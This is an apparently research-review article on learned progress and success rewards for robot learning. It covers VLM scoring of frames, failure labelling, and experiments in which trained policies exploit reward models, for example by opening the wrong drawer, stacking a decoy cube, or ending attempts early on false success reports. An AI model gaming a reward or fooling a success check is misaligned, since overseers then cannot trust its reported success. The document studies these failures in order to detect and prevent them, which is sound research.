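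Hiding the decisive view made 24 of 26 evaluators worse at judging direction. None could report that the view was insufficient, partly because they were given no way to do so. On 22 videos that showed nothing of the task, Liang and colleagues made the seven VLMs choose between "closer" and "further" for each pair of frames. Six chose "closer" on 55% to 99% of the steps. When the same models could give each frame a percentage, they mostly left it unchanged, which is sensible when the video contains no evidence of progress.

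Another test kept the video fixed and changed the instruction. In 322 cases, the robot had finished a narrower task, such as placing one object, but not the full task. The narrower task should therefore score higher, whereas a score based only on elapsed time would be the same for both. The VLMs scored the narrower task higher in 68% to 90% of cases, so their scores depend at least partly on the assigned task. The Robo-Dopamine models did so in only 29% to 38%.

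### How the question changes the answer

The same VLM can give quite different results depending on how researchers query it. The table shows results from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash for three kinds of query.

| What the model receives | Precision on falls | Recall on falls | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two frames, one second apart | 0.287 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| All frames in order | 0.688 | 0.196 | 0.305 |
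| All frames shuffled (GVL) | 0.167 | 0.422 | 0.240 |

For all seven VLMs, switching from pairs to whole videos raised precision and lowered recall. A model that sees the whole video may smooth over small changes, but the pair query also forces a choice, while the whole-video query allows equal scores. Shuffling gave the worst F1 of the three, so a remedy that helped an older Gemini model does not seem to help this one detect falls.

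Adding cameras made a larger difference. On 205 clips with three synchronised views, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 with pair queries rose from 0.348 with one camera to 0.514 with all three, so some of the missed falls were probably hard to see with one camera.

### Labelling errors and recoveries

Other work from 2026 found the same gap between tracking order and detecting mistakes. Qin and colleagues, who had shown it in Robometer's scores around retries, also found it in their version of RECAP's value function. That function separated successful attempts from failed ones perfectly, but scored the state before a mistake above the state where the correction began in only 30% of comparisons. *ProgressFlip* reports that TimeRewarder had a VOC of 0.998 on two long real-robot tasks, but scored 49 on a measure of whether its scores reveal the failures that made a person take over, where guessing would score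 50.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests how models score a robot's behaviour after a mistake. Its 35-task benchmark includes recordings that start from the same kind of error, after which the robot ignores the error, corrects it, or tries and fails to correct it. In these tests, models with good forward-progress scores could respond poorly when the robot undid its work. Even models with good task understanding had trouble recognising a successful recovery.

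These results suggest training on labels that do not rise with time, but researchers still have to decide how to label mistakes. *Grana* (2026) keeps the label constant during a mistake. In its example, a robot loses a screw, picks up a drill, carries it to the empty hole, puts it back and returns for the screw. The robot keeps moving for 19 seconds, but the label stays at six ninths until the robot starts to restore the lost work.

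*ProgressFlip* requires only that the predicted change in progress be negative during failure. In its data, a person takes over when a policy is about to fail. Frames from the same stage of the task before the takeover count as failure, and frames after it count as recovery. The method doesn't fix the size of the drop because some policies stall while others undo their work. Requiring the change to equal minus the elapsed time reduced failure detection on a table-clearing task from 92 to 60. One weakness is that good movements early in the stage also count as failure.

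The labels seem to help. In tests by *ProgressFlip*'s developers, policies that copied recordings weighted by its scores succeeded in 71% of trials on average across six tasks, compared with 47% when the same procedure used TimeRewarder's scores.

In their parcel and medicine-bottle recordings, Wang and colleagues make the label fall gradually during each error, then rise again towards the end of the stage. The label never falls faster than it was rising before the error. This limit is a convention, not a measurement of how much progress the robot lost. They also replace VOC with the rank correlation between a model's scores and these labels. In the slipping-drawer example, if the labels followed how far the drawer was open, a perfect model would score 1 on this measure, and a model that followed only elapsed time would score 0.71.

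Better labels do not remove aliasing. In one example from *ProgressCompass* (2026), a robot pressed something eight times, and the progress models gave every press the same score. Supplying the correct context cut the models' errors by about four fifths, but context the models estimated themselves helped far less.

Wang and colleagues' model, REMORA, therefore carries a small memory from frame to frame. It predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. When an ambiguous frame produces more than one peak, REMORA picks the peak nearest its previous estimate instead of averaging them. On the bottle task, this gave an average error of 0.033, compared with 0.060 from taking the median of the same predictions.

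The comparison with SARM, which was trained on the same labels, is less clear. On the bottle task, REMORA had a slightly lower average error (0.033 against 0.035) and much smoother scores, but SARM's scores had a higher rank correlation with the labels (0.978 against 0.959). Only 25 of the 120 test recordings contained a mistake, so these averages mostly describe recordings without one.

### When a ranking is enough

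Some uses of a progress score do not require it to fall at the right moment. For each of the 28 tasks in which some attempts got further than others, Liang and colleagues picked the attempt with the highest final score. This was the most complete attempt in 85% of cases with GPT-6.1 Sol's scores and 75% with Flora-Rewarder's, compared with 44% for a random choice. They also ranked all the attempts and kept the top tenth, as someone might do to collect training data for a policy. With Robometer's scores, every attempt they kept was fully complete, and with RoboReward's, 93% were, compared with 47% for a random selection.

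RoboReward is therefore a good filter despite having the worst F1 on falls of any specialised model. Elapsed time would be useless for filtering because it gives every finished attempt the same score. In their survey of progress models, Zhang and colleagues point out that filtering and ranking mainly test comparative judgement, so success at them does not show that the scores measure progress. That hardly matters to someone who only wants to discard bad recordings, but stopping a robot before it does damage requires a score that falls while the attempt is still under way.

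A very low VOC is still probably a good reason not to use a model's scores. In successful demonstrations, the task advances with time, so a model that cannot recover the order of the frames is missing something basic. When Ma and colleagues tested GVL for weighting demonstrations, the two tasks on which the robot got worse had the lowest VOCs, 0.09 and 0.19, while the other five had VOCs of at least 0.43. With ten trials per task, this evidence is only suggestive.

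## What happens when a policy is trained against a learned reward

A score that is good enough for filtering recordings may still make a poor reward. Filtering applies the score to attempts that already exist, whereas a policy in training changes its behaviour to raise the score. A scoring error that affects a few attempts at the start of training can therefore affect many more by the end.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy using only an off-the-shelf VLM's yes-or-no judgments of whether a simulated robot arm had finished assembling a nut as the reward. Over five training runs, the policy's reward rose, but it never completed the task. The VLM often classified the task as complete when the arm had only picked up the nut.

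The same thing happens with progress scores. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 40 tasks, most of them simulated. The robots began with random movements and had no demonstrations or success signal, only a model's estimate of their progress. When that model was GPT-5 or Gemini, most failed policies had found behaviour that scored well without doing the task. Policies reached a success rate of at least 50% on only seven tasks with GPT-5 and five with Gemini. They reached it on 24 tasks with the team's own model, SOLE-R1, which describes what has changed in the video before giving each score. Policies that failed with SOLE-R1 also received low scores more often than those that failed with GPT-5 or Gemini. When SOLE-R1 was trained only on expert videos, with some stretches reversed, policies exploited its scores much more, which supports the case for collecting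 real failures.

Failures like these are easy to detect by checking a sample of attempts, because true success stays low. An error is harder to notice when true success rises at the same time.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They used a diffusion policy, a network that refines random noise into a short sequence of movements. It learned first from demonstrations, then from 5,040 attempts of its own with one of several rewards. Robometer and RoboReward-8B, the general-purpose reward models described earlier, each scored whole attempts from eight video frames. For comparison, the simulator's true completion signal measured how far the middle drawer was open at the end, up to the 54 millimetres that counted as success.

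Luo and colleagues counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer did not open far enough and the upper drawer opened more than 20 millimetres. Training with Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9 points. Training with the true signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6 points, though the 95% interval for the change in wrong-object failures includes zero.

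They then ran some of the policies, without further training, on a real arm in a matching scene, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong object, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong object, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
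| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | Not tested | Not tested |

The simulated result is fairly reliable. Wrong-object failures increased in all five Robometer runs and in three more on a second machine. On the real arm, the difference between Robometer and the true signal was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

### Why the usual checks pass

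Before training, a developer would normally check whether the reward model separates successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 on the initial policy's attempts, which looks good.

That figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure:

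A(all failures) = λ · A(wrong object) + (1 − λ) · A(other failures)

Here λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The initial policy failed 424 times in 512 attempts, and 72 of those failures were wrong-object ones, so λ is 0.17. Robometer's AUROC was 0.914 against the other failures but only 0.539 against wrong-object failures, which is close to guessing:

0.17 · 0.539 + 0.83 · 0.914 = 0.850

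The overall AUROC is high because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. On attempts from a second starting policy and its trained versions, Robometer's overall AUROC was 0.813, even though it scored wrong-object failures above successes more often than not (AUROC 0.372).

Luo and colleagues also scored the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all the scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer's score does depend on the type of task. But it barely depends on which drawer the instruction names. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, compared with 0.60 for attempts that opened the top one. RoboReward-8B had the same weakness.

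The success rate, which is the other usual check, rose during training because failures that made little progress were replaced by both successes and wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues traced this by testing each policy from the same starting conditions before and after training. In five runs from the second starting policy, 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures.

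### How training multiplies an error

A simple model explains why both outcomes grow. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, measured by the KL divergence and weighted by β. The best policy then multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by the exponential of its reward r divided by β:

new share ∝ old share · exp(r/β)

The shares are then rescaled to add up to 1. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from where it started toward the highest scores.

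The invented example below uses shares close to those of the drawer policy, with β = 0.5. For simplicity, all attempts with the same outcome have the same score.

| Outcome | Old share | Score | exp(r/β) | Old share × exp(r/β) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 33% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.78 | 4.76 | 0.67 | 26% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

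The shares of success and the wrong-object error both nearly double, although success has the higher score. If the wrong object scored 0.20 instead, its share would shrink to about 10%, and success would grow more than it does now, to about 40%. Other failures would make up about 49%.

With a large β, an outcome becomes more common when its average score is above the average for all attempts. In the example, the overall average is 0.38 and a wrong-object failure scores 0.78. Robometer's measured averages on the initial policy's attempts were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. A reward model can therefore rank every success above every wrong-object failure and still make those failures more common.

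With a small β, the highest scores determine the outcome. Luo and colleagues tested this with a simpler policy that could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns for a frozen network. In one run with Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. This is the more familiar kind of reward exploitation, in which the true success rate falls. Gentler training would not have solved the drawer problem, though, because wrong-object failures had already increased by the earliest checkpoint.

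The formula describes an idealised policy, whereas the main experiments used an algorithm that limits the size of each update. Training can also create behaviour that the initial policy never showed. Luo and colleagues tested the formula by reweighting the initial policy's 512 attempts until the average reward rose as much as it had in training. For Robometer, the reweighting predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The actual increases over all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. For another reward, it predicted about twice the actual gain in success. The formula therefore seems to predict the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

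### A prediction made before training

The same reasoning can reveal a bad reward before training. Luo and colleagues tested this on a task in which the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the target. In this case, it matters whether decoy stacks score higher than target stacks, not whether they score above the overall average.

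Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second of two positions. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, position affected the score more than which cube was stacked. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that the error would grow only if the decoy was in the second position, and they fixed their predictions before training began.

| Arrangement | Prediction for decoy stacks | Before training | After Robometer training |
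|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, target second | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, decoy either near-red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the last two arrangements, Robometer was a good reward and raised success to 88% and 84%. In the first, training on true success removed the decoy stacks that Robometer had made more common. The second result also shows that a good training run can be misleading, since swapping the two cubes was enough to make it a bad one.

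To use this method on a new task, a developer runs the initial policy, labels the outcomes and compares the average score of each error with that of the attempts it could replace. This took 120 to 512 attempts in Luo and colleagues' studies, few enough for a person to label by watching video. The comparison was right in all nine of their main studies, seven of them before training. But the method can only assess errors that someone has thought to label and that the initial policy already makes.

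### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues' fix removes credit for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, they restore the simulator to its state at each of the eight frames, return every object the instruction does not name to its starting position, and render the frame again. They then score the new frames with the same Robometer model. If the arm opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show the arm in the same place but the upper drawer back in its starting position.

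With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as with the true completion signal. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and decoy stacks disappeared. On the real arm, the repaired policies opened the correct drawer in 18.3% of trials and the wrong one in 10.8%.

In one control, rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not solve the problem, so the reset is what matters. A second control gave zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes on the drawer task, the arm had also nudged another drawer, and training with this rule cut successes to 25 out of 512.

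The repair needs no outcome labels, but it requires a simulator that can restore past states and a person to specify which objects the instruction names. Policies can train this way in simulation and then run on real robots, as these did, but a robot that learns directly in a kitchen cannot use the repair. The reset also hides damage to other objects. If an arm knocks over a vase on its way to the drawer, the new frames show the vase standing, so a designer who cares about the vase would need a separate penalty.

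### True signals and learned models of success

In these experiments, the true success signal did not amplify the error in either task. The signal was a yes or no for stacking and a measure of how far the middle drawer had opened in the other task. Although the learned models of success were meant to measure the same thing, they gave high scores to actions that looked right but involved the wrong object.

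A learned model need not have this flaw. Luo and colleagues also trained a small classifier for the drawer task on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator, including attempts by policies that had been trained against learned rewards. It scored wrong-object failures below the average attempt. Training the second starting policy with this classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. The outcome depends on how the model scores the errors that the policy can make, and this classifier was trained on labelled examples of them.

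The evidence is narrow. The main experiments cover two simulated tasks, two general-purpose reward models and one type of policy, trained separately for each task. The real-robot test covers only the drawer. Both scenes contained an object easily mistaken for the target, and the initial policies chose it in 14% to 20% of attempts. Even with the simpler policy, whose rewards included an older image-and-text model, wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of 20 runs. The results show that a rising success rate can hide a growing error, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

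### When a success model ends the attempt

A learned success signal has more influence if it also determines when an attempt ends. Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, used a method on a real robot in which the reward at each step is the predicted progress, between 0 and 1, minus 1. When the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6, the reward for that step is the predicted progress without the 1 subtracted, and the attempt ends.

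Every earlier step has a reward of zero or less, so the robot gains nothing by waiting just short of success. But it gains from a false report of success, much like the robot that triggered an emergency stop in the earlier example. In drawer attempts from the simpler policy's training, Luo and colleagues found that the 0.6 threshold would have accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of successes. It would also have accepted the failures earlier, at step 236 on average, compared with step 295 for the successes. If predicted progress were 0.5 throughout, stopping 59 steps sooner would raise the total reward by about 30 points. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 still ranked these failures above successes. When Luo and colleagues trained the diffusion policy on the total reward from this method, the success rate rose by 5.7 percentage points and the rate of wrong-object failures rose by 11.1.

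Liang and colleagues had much better results with the same method. In their first task, a robot had to move a bowl from a dish rack to the table. During training, Robometer correctly detected 18 successes with no false positives, while RoboReward correctly detected 6 and gave 45 false positives. In the second task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put on the lid. Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, but RoboReward left it at 20% because it often classified corn dropped beside the pot as a success and let the robot move on to the lid. Robometer may have worked here because a bowl is easier to tell from the objects around it than one drawer is from another, but the comparison does not test this explanation.

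A stricter threshold can help when false reports of success have lower confidence than true ones, but not when the wrong outcome scores as high as the right one. *VLAW* (2026) accepts an attempt only if a VLM gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which produced substantially fewer false positives than using the VLM's direct answer.

Gumbsch and colleagues instead improve the VLM's instruction before training, using 3 to 10 demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. A second VLM sees examples of the first one's mistakes and rewrites the instruction, and the new version replaces the old one if it does better on the demonstrations. Correctly rejecting unfinished attempts counts 100 times as much as recognising finished ones. This weighting could favour an instruction that never reports success, so they repeat the search from different starting points. The rewritten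 instructions improved learning on several simulated tasks and let a real robot arm learn to put a lid on a pot. Since the demonstrations contain only successful attempts, the method mainly teaches the VLM not to report success too early, and provides no examples of acting on the wrong object.

### Fewer failures, but harder ones to detect

A policy can become harder for a learned model to judge even when it trains on the true signal. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated arm placed a cube in a tray. The policy was updated using only successes confirmed by the simulator, while a VLM judged the final images without influencing training. The policy succeeded 97.0% of the time on average during training, compared with 66.8% for the untrained policy.

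The policy often failed by leaving the cube hanging from the gripper above the tray floor. The VLM wrongly accepted 31.1% of these failures from the untrained policy and 50.0% from the policy in training. The VLM had not changed, but in more of the remaining failures the cube was below the tray's rim, which hid the gap under the cube from a low camera. In a separate test, the VLM accepted 148 of 160 such failures with the cube below the rim and none of 160 with the cube above it.

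The policy had not learned to fool the VLM, whose answers played no part in its training. Wrongly accepted failures of this kind also fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts, because failures became much rarer. Part of the shift came from how Guan and colleagues updated the policy, since repeating the updates without selecting successes raised the acceptance rate to 41.4%. The figure for the policy in training comes from only 175 failures in 10,000 attempts. Still, a success model's error rate on an untrained policy may poorly predict its error rate on the trained one, so developers who rely on such a model need to test it again after training.

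## What the designer no longer specifies, and what remains

A learned reward needs testing before and after training, which uses up some of the effort it saves. The hand-built drawer reward is a convenient place to count the savings:

r = −1·d + 5·x + 10·done

In the table, d is the distance from the gripper to the handle, x is how far the drawer is open, and "done" becomes 1 when the drawer is open far enough. The table lists what a designer has to supply for each part of the task. The last column assumes the progress score is used as a potential, so only the success signal defines the goal.

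| Part of the task | Hand-built reward | Frame order | Success signal | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the handle (−1·d) | Trackers for gripper and handle; a distance measure; a weight | Videos that show the reach | Nothing, but the robot gets no guidance | Videos that show the reach |
| Pulling the drawer (5·x) | A tracker or sensor; a weight | Videos that show the pull | Nothing, but the robot gets no guidance | Videos that show the pull |
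| Finishing (10·done) | A sensor; a threshold; a bonus | Videos that end with an open drawer, which set no exact boundary | A sensor, a person or a classifier; a threshold | The same as for the success signal |
| Balancing the parts | Three weights | A scale for the score | Nothing | One weight between score and success |
| Ending the episode | A rule | A rule | A rule, usually to stop at success | The same rule, with the potential set to 0 at the end |

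With both signals, the designer needs no object trackers, distance measure or weights for individual movements. If a person or a classifier judges success from camera images, the drawer needs no sensor either. This can spare the designer a lot of equipment. Singh and colleagues list earlier projects that needed new equipment for each task, including thermal cameras to follow liquids, motion capture to follow objects and accelerometers to detect whether a door was open. The videos also don't need a record of motor commands, which copying demonstrations would require but a hand-built reward would not.

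Real hand-built rewards are much longer than the drawer formula. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) reprints the one that ManiSkill2 uses for opening a cabinet door. It has over 100 lines of code and more than 20 hand-set numbers, including a weight of 3 on the gripper's angle and a constant of −7 that the code raises as the robot passes each stage. The code still contains a comment in which a developer asks whether one of the bounds is wrong. ManiSkill's developers say they spent over a month on this reward.

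Mu and colleagues replace it with two yes-or-no tests: whether the robot has grasped the handle, and whether the door is open far enough. For each stage, they train a classifier to distinguish attempts that got past the stage from attempts that did not. The reward is

r = k + ⅓·tanh(c)

where k is the number of the current stage, c is that stage's classifier output, and tanh squeezes c into the range from −1 to 1. The factor of ⅓ keeps every state in a later stage above every state in an earlier one. The two tests take seven lines of code and one hand-set number. Policies trained with the learned rewards on new objects did better than policies trained on the success signal alone, and on some tasks about as well as with the human-written reward.

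This count leaves out the numbers that came with the benchmark. Someone had to choose the minimum door opening and the maximum speed of 0.1 metres per second in its success test. The stage tests were also necessary. When Mu and colleagues used only the final success signal to learn a reward for picking up and placing objects, that reward could not train new policies on new objects. Frame order can replace such tests on short tasks, but SARM, the shirt-folding system, again relies on people to mark the stages.

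### The choices that remain

Neither signal removes the following decisions, and several of them replace a decision in the hand-built reward.

| Choice | What can go wrong in the drawer task |
|---|---|
| Which videos count as expert | Demonstrators who yank the drawer set the standard for the robot |
| Where each video starts and stops | If filming continues for 5 seconds after a 10-second task, the newly opened drawer gets a progress label of 0.67 |
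| Camera view | An overhead camera may hide how far the drawer has moved |
| Frame rate | At a high frame rate, neighbouring frames look almost identical, so the score barely changes between them |
| Discount factor | A low one makes the open drawer worth almost nothing at the start |
| Negative examples | Without near misses, a classifier may accept a half-open drawer |
| Success threshold | A lenient one rewards false successes, and a strict one rejects real ones |
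| End of the episode | The robot may gain by waiting or by stopping early |
| Weight between the signals | A progress term that is too small gives no guidance |
| Wording of the instruction | "Open the drawer" does not specify which drawer, or how far |

Some of these choices depend on each other. Suppose opening the drawer takes 10 seconds and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. If the robot acts 10 times a second, a reward of 1 for success is worth 0.37 at the start. At 50 actions a second, it is worth 0.007.

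Researchers often leave such settings out of their papers. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined ten papers closely and found only one that fully described its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and time step.

### How often experts write the wrong reward

The designer still has to specify a lot, so the case for learned rewards depends partly on how badly people do when they write rewards by hand. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a small grid. The agent had to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty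 or not.

Of the 30 rewards, 53% failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout the best policy under the reward did not achieve the best result on the real goal. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were far apart. One participant gave the agent 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely.

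Booth and colleagues traced such errors to how participants reasoned. In their comments, 83% rated how good each state was in itself, while only 30% considered how rewards add up over time. A progress score also rates how good each state is, so a designer who uses it directly as the reward repeats the same mistake, as with the robot that waits beside a nearly open drawer. When the score is learned, the designer no longer has to write the ratings but still has to understand how a policy will act to maximize their sum.

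The experiment covers one artificial task, so 53% is not a general error rate. Participants had only an hour, and some were advanced undergraduates, but real rewards have many more than four numbers. The algorithms could learn from the true goal alone, yet 97% of participants made the task harder by adding other terms.

A correct reward can still be a poor choice for a particular learning setup. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and for each factor ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the real goal. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. A learned reward has no obvious protection against this problem, because its developers also tune it alongside a particular algorithm.

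### Reward code written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions, so hand-writing is no longer the only alternative to learning them from video. In *Eureka* (2023), a language model's rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one set of simulated robot tasks and on 15 of 20 dexterity tasks in another. Most of the model's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, so it was not simply reproducing what experts had written.

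Trying many rewards is a large part of the method. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a run in which a language model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button. The best produced a policy with 89% success, and the worst produced one with 0%. Eureka kept the best by checking each policy's benchmark score, so it still depended on a measure of success. Of the six published methods the paper compares, only one works without that score. It uses a vision-language model to judge video of each policy, and it was less consistent on simulated care tasks and humanoid robots, where success is harder to see.

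A stronger search does not correct a bad measure of success. Some of the benchmark's own rewards for humanoid walking and crawling were easy to exploit. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned at least 75% of the available reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies, one hopping backwards and the other rocking in place, scored about as well. People wrote those rewards, so these results are as much evidence against hand-built rewards as against automated ones.

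In a simulator that reports positions and forces, reward code written by a language model is probably the better starting point. It needs no videos, a designer can read it, and adding a penalty for force takes one line. In an ordinary kitchen, the code would need trackers and sensors that a camera-based reward doesn't. People comparing attempts can judge how an action is done as well as its result, but this takes more of their time. Singh and colleagues asked for at most 75 yes-or-no labels per task, and they put the number of comparisons in Christiano and colleagues' experiments at about a thousand. They add that attempts are hard to compare early in training, when all of them may be equally bad.

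### The argument for letting demonstrations define the task

A stronger claim is that demonstrations could replace specification altogether. The argument needs four premises:

1. The demonstrator was pursuing the intended task.
2. Everything that matters is visible in the video.
3. Progress is what changes with time.
4. The score remains right for whatever the policy goes on to do.

If all four hold, a policy that raises the score is doing what the designer wanted.

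The premise about the demonstrator's aim is usually the safest. Someone asked to open a drawer nearly always opens it, and whoever collects the videos can discard the exceptions. A demonstrator can also show a preference that would be hard to put into words, such as easing the drawer past a sticky point. The main objection is that one video is consistent with many tasks. If the top drawer is also the nearest to the robot, a video of someone opening it does not show which of these facts mattered. Varying the scene helps, and so does an instruction, although Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of progress models that language can leave out physical details. The demonstrator can also be a software agent. Mu and colleagues' 200 cabinet demonstrations came from an agent trained by reinforcement learning, so they show what that agent's own reward encouraged.

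People can often see whether a robot has finished a task, which supports the premise about visibility. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a correlation of 0.83 between two raters' judgements of completion. A designer can move a badly placed camera, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* that images alone cannot fully determine the forces and contact a robot needs to carry out a task. Human video adds a difficulty, because a grip that is gentle with a human hand may not be gentle with a metal gripper, even if the two grips look much the same on camera.

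Yang and colleagues state the premise about progress as an assumption. It suits tasks with a single goal and no mishaps, and no other source of labels for the middle of a task requires as little effort. But many things a designer cares about, such as a clean floor or an unbroken glass, should stay the same throughout a good demonstration. Frame order contains information only about features that vary within a video, so it leaves out most of what a careful demonstrator preserves.

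The last premise is the weakest. The best evidence for it is that large models trained on successes and failures have improved real robots on tasks such as moving a bowl. However, a model that is right about every demonstration can still be wrong about the behaviour it encourages, because training changes which states the policy visits and favours those that the model scores too highly. In one simulation, this led an arm to learn to open the wrong drawer.

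Potential-based shaping makes errors in the last two premises much less serious, because the success signal then defines the goal. But it also means the demonstrations no longer define the task.

### Four things frame order cannot convey

**A glass the demonstrator never endangered.** Suppose a glass stands on top of the cabinet in every video. Take a simple utility

u = w₁·x + w₂·b

where x is how far the drawer is open, and b is 1 if the glass is broken and 0 otherwise. Frame ranking depends only on the difference between two frames:

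uᵢ − uⱼ = w₁(xᵢ − xⱼ) + w₂(bᵢ − bⱼ)

The glass never breaks in the videos, so b is 0 in every frame and the last term disappears. A weight of −5 on breaking the glass fits them exactly as well as a weight of +5. Rank2Reward's discriminator would offer some protection, because a broken glass looks unlike anything in the demonstrations, but it would also penalise a harmless new vase.

A success signal can teach the robot not to break the glass only if it depends on whether the glass breaks. A switch in the drawer frame detects only the drawer's position, but a person who judges the whole attempt can mark it as a failure if something breaks. Even then, the robot has to break some glasses before it learns to avoid breaking them.

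*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests a more cautious approach to a similar problem with hand-written rewards. It treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, given the situations the designer had in mind. When the agent meets something new, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain, it plans to avoid risk. The same reasoning applied to demonstrations would leave the value of the glass uncertain instead of assuming it has none. This would still require a list of the features the agent should be uncertain about.

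The designer still has to set any limit on force, because pulling a drawer gently and pulling it hard can produce nearly the same video. A success signal from the same camera does not help. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a policy for scratching a patient's arm scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it at one point pressed with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A force sensor could be used to mark such an attempt as a failure, but the designer would have to choose the sensor as well as the limit.

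Putting limits in the robot's controller is often safer, because they apply there from the first attempt. Johannsmeier and Narang do this for speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The controller applies the same limits whether a person is guiding the arm or the policy is moving it. These limits cover only motion, so a designer worried about force would need a separate one.

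Suppose the demonstrator always taps the top of the cabinet before reaching for the handle. Frame ranking scores the tap higher than every earlier frame, so a policy that uses the score as its reward may learn to tap too. We can't tell from the videos alone whether the tap is a habit or loosens a stuck latch.

A success signal works well here. If the tap is useless and takes 20 of the 120 steps, skipping it raises the discounted value of success from 0.30 to 0.37 at γ = 0.99. If the tap loosens the latch, attempts without it fail. The robot can therefore learn whether the tap is needed by trying the task with and without it, provided that the reason for the step affects success. If the signal only checks whether a meal is ready, for example, washing hands before cooking would appear useless.

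Singh and colleagues object to demonstrations partly because the point of reinforcement learning is for the robot to discover its own way of doing a task. A discriminator penalises any unfamiliar route. With a success signal and a potential, a faster route earns more reward even if no expert took it, although the robot has to find it without much help from the score.

A robot may learn shortcuts that the designer does not want. Mu and colleagues removed all single-door cabinets from their door-opening tasks because a robot given only a success signal readily learns to open them by kicking the side of the door. If the signal depends only on whether the door is open, a kick earns the same reward as a clever new grip.

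### Choosing data as a form of specification

Removing those cabinets was a decision about the task, although it does not appear in the reward formula. The same is true of discarding a clumsy video, photographing books in several slots of a shelf, or labelling a half-inserted memory module as a failure. Each of these choices changes which behaviour earns reward. On this view, learning a reward moves the specification from code into data, where it is harder to inspect. A colleague can question a weight of 5 on opening the drawer, but would have trouble finding the equivalent choice in 100 videos.

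The usual reply is that people judge outcomes more easily than they write formulas. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. One of them watched 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, and picked the better clip in each pair. Eleven practitioners then tried to set eight reward weights to match those judgements. Five saw only the total reward their weights gave each clip, while the other six also saw a score for overall agreement with the judgements.

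The unaided practitioners adjusted their weights about 50 times on average, and policies trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time. With five people and a standard error of 20 percentage points, that means one reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. For practitioners who had the agreement score, the average landing rate was 63%. The groups are tiny, but the practitioners had examples of the judgements and still struggled to turn those judgements into numbers.

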